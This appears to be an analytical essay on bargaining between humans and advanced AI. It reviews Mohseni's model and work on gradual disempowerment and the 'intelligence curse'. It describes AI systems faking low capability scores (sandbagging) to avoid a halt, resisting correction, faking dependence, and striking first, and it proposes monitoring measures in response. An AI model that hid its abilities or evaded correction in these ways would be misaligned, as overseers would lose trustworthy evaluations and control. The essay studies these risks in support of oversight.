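Humans would also need to know when to halt AI development. Suppose they stop developing any system that tests as highly capable, that continued development is worth 100 to such a system, and that testers catch a faked low score 60 percent of the time. Faking then has a 40 percent chance of gaining 100, so it is worth 40 on average, and a capable system will do it if the disadvantages to it amount to less than 40. An aligned system has the same incentive, because it would also like its development to continue. As long as highly capable systems are rare enough that humans go on developing those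 with low scores, every capable system hides its ability. Humans then learn little from a low score, and a faked one is not evidence of bad intentions. This result assumes that systems understand the rule and plan around it. Mohseni cites an experiment in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests.

### Leverage belongs to whoever controls the bottleneck

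The discussion so far has treated humans as one bargaining party. Suppose instead that AI needs people to repair its power stations, and that workers in either of two countries could do it. Each country's people had 60 before AI and would have 40 if AI did no business with them. One country asks for terms that would leave it with 80, the other offers to accept 79, and the bidding continues down to 40. The country that gets the work ends up with 40, the same as the one that doesn't and less than either had before AI, however badly AI needs the repairs.

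Mohseni concludes that dependence protects people only if nobody else can undercut them. The two countries could agree to bargain together, but each would be tempted to leave the agreement. People who control a true chokepoint don't need such an agreement, because nobody can undercut them.

In another computed example, 5 percent of the population controls the chips that AI relies on. This group stays above its old position without any alignment until AI independence reaches 0.92. The majority needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when AI independence is only 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap comes from assuming that the majority bargains more weakly and would lose more in a breakdown. This seems reasonable, since people who can easily replace one another usually bargain badly. But if the majority had the small group's bargaining power and losses, it would need no alignment at an independence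 of 0.5.

### The assumptions, and three objections

Several of the model's inputs are assumptions about the future:

- AI independence rises with capability. New tasks for humans or clumsy robots could prevent this, even if AI became brilliant at research.
- Humans become less able to hurt AI, relative to what it can produce, while AI becomes better at bargaining and at hurting humans.
- AI goals are insatiable. An AI always has a use for more resources, and the value of each extra unit to it grows without limit compared with what that unit is worth to humans.

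The claim that alignment must be near-perfect depends entirely on AI having insatiable goals. Among the cases in Mohseni's calculations where AI is highly independent, bargains strongly and could hurt humans badly, the typical required alignment is 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grows with capability and 0.51 if it doesn't. The limit on exchange rests on a weaker assumption, that the AI has a use for every resource humans have. An AI that wanted only half the world's resources could leave the rest alone without giving up anything it wanted.

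Whether AI systems will have such goals is an open question. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, contrasts a system that advises on one stock trade within the next minute with a system that tries to make as much money as possible, forever. Only the second would have a reason to take everything. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will take precautions.

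Barnett argues that AI will have less reason to harm humans as they become less important. Hunter-gatherers are very rarely an obstacle to anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to fight them. In the same way, as AI grew stronger, harming humans would become easier but achieve less. Bales similarly argues that an AI wants power over humans if it can use their labour or has something to fear from them, and that a sufficiently advanced one might have neither reason.

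A critic could reply that people destroy wild animals' habitats without having anything against the animals, and that AI systems could treat humans the same way. Barnett expects humans to do better than animals for three reasons. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems might adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, because each of them could one day be the weaker one. And humans might enhance themselves enough to keep up with AI.

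Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If AI can get what it wants without taking anything that humans have, humans lose nothing in a breakdown and keep their old position. But an AI that wants more land, energy and materials can make humans poorer by outbidding them, even if it doesn't see them as a threat. Barnett's example of hunter-gatherers only partly supports his case, since their ancestors had nearly all the habitable land and farmers took most of it. His norm against harming the weak would help if it covered humans, but AI systems could protect one another without protecting humans.

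Mohseni adds that people may want more than material comfort. Suppose the ability to correct AI makes up a fifth of their welfare. Even an AI with a limited goal would rather avoid correction. To accept human control, it needs an alignment of at least 0.33 if humans would correct it 10 percent of the time, and at least 0.71 if they would correct it half the time. The better human oversight works, the more aligned the AI has to be to accept it.

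Others object that growth will make humans easy to support, since a comfortable life for everyone might take only a tiny fraction of an economy a thousand times larger. Mohseni replies that an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to give them even that. But growth can greatly reduce how much the AI has to care. An AI with a capability of 1,000 and all the bargaining power needs an alignment of 0.998 if resources are five times as productive in human hands as before, but only 0.73 if they are a thousand times as productive. The outcome depends on whether human needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow. Better technology can reduce the land it takes to feed a person, but not to zero, while an open-ended goal has no natural limit. An AI with a limited goal and a little goodwill would probably support humans well.

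The third objection is that law will protect humans whatever AI wants. Robin Hanson hopes it will, and Salib and Goldstein also rely on law. Mohseni replies that contracts stop restraining an AI once it has little to gain from trade with humans, and that a law against theft is just one way to make a breakdown worse for the AI. If a law still holds after humans have lost all their leverage, something else must be enforcing it. That could be another AI, in which case that AI's attitude to humans matters, or a rule built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

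This is a strong reply, but it does not fully answer the argument in *Against Coercion* that property rights would also protect AI systems from one another. How much that helps humans depends on whether AI systems could deny humans those rights without putting their own property at risk. Human governments have often done something similar, seizing a minority's property while still protecting everyone else's.

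### If the independent party is the owners of AI

AI may remain a tool that does what its owners want. Mohseni's model still applies in that case, with the owners in place of the AI and their concern for other people in place of alignment. The question becomes what happens to everyone else when a government or company that owns the AI no longer needs their work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that replacing human workers with AI would remove a protection that people hardly notice because they have always had it. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies mostly sell things that people want to people who earn money by working. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If machines did all this work, elections might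 continue while governments had less and less reason to care about the results.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the absolute case, they can no longer afford necessities because competition from machines has raised the price of land and energy. The relative case would count as a success under Mohseni's comparison with life before AI if people's incomes had risen, unless the comparison also included the value of their control.

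*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) looks for evidence in countries that depend on oil or minerals. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse. One explanation is that a ruler who gets money from oil or minerals has little reason to pay for schools. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

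Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with resource wealth built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. In Mohseni's terms, Omanis had leverage because they could impose costs, even though their ruler did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also cite the ancient shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a few chariot-riding warriors could dominate the battlefield and the rest of society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and economic inequality fell.

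Norway is the hopeful case. Its state oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and oil does not seem to have weakened its democracy. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades. All these governments still needed people, though, at least to run and defend the country.

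Governments could tax AI and give the money to everyone, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem to the state. Citizens would then live on payments from a government that depended less on their taxes. Countries that taxed AI heavily to support their people might also fall behind competitors that did not.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people steadily lose influence. This assumption is a weakness because people losing their jobs would still have votes for some time and could use them to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend part of their profits on preventing that, but it is uncertain how well this would work.

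Human owners differ from a misaligned AI in ways that should help. Most have friends and relatives among the rest of humanity, and even a very rich person can consume only so much. It is therefore less natural to assume that their goals are insatiable, although some would want to settle Mars or defeat rival owners, which could use up any amount of resources. Many owners would also have to agree before they could stop supporting everyone else, while copies of a single AI might act together at once.

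Drago and Laine's main proposal is to keep people economically necessary for as long as possible. They want developers to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them, and they eventually want each person to control AI systems that work for them. They would also protect society against AI-enabled attacks, because fear of such attacks is a common argument for concentrating control of AI. In addition, they would strengthen democratic institutions before those institutions come under pressure. Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of the economy, require human oversight of important decisions and tax AI income more heavily. They think limits on AI would mostly delay the problem, since the more money a limit costs, the harder companies and countries will try to get around it.

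### Using leverage while it lasts

Mohseni makes six proposals for the period in which humans still have leverage:

- Monitor how far AI depends on humans, and not only how capable it is.
- Preserve the ability to impose costs on AI if bargaining fails.
- Build devices that commit AI to future terms while humans can still halt development.
- Do not let the decision to halt depend on capability alone, since that gives capable systems a reason to hide what they can do.
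- Make the expected penalty for a misaligned version at least as large as the share that aligned versions leave to humans, and choose monitors from outside the AI population they watch.
- Treat control over computing as a question of who benefits as well as a question of safety.

Two of these could work against each other. An AI that knows humans can cripple it, and suspects they will, has a reason to attack first. It would have less reason if humans had also committed to rules about when they would use that power, so the binding terms probably need to cover both sides. Mohseni's model leaves out this danger, because its AI can hide its ability from humans who might halt it but cannot attack them first.

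Using AI independence instead of capability as the trigger for a halt is also difficult. If systems knew that humans would halt when independence passed some level, they would have the same reason to appear more dependent than they were. Independence may be harder to hide than capability, though, since much of it consists of robots, factories and power lines that inspectors can count.

A government or company that controlled the supply of chips could use its control to protect itself and leave everyone else exposed. Most people would be safer if whoever controls the chips had to answer to the public, and the public is more likely to win that concession while the economy still depends on its work.
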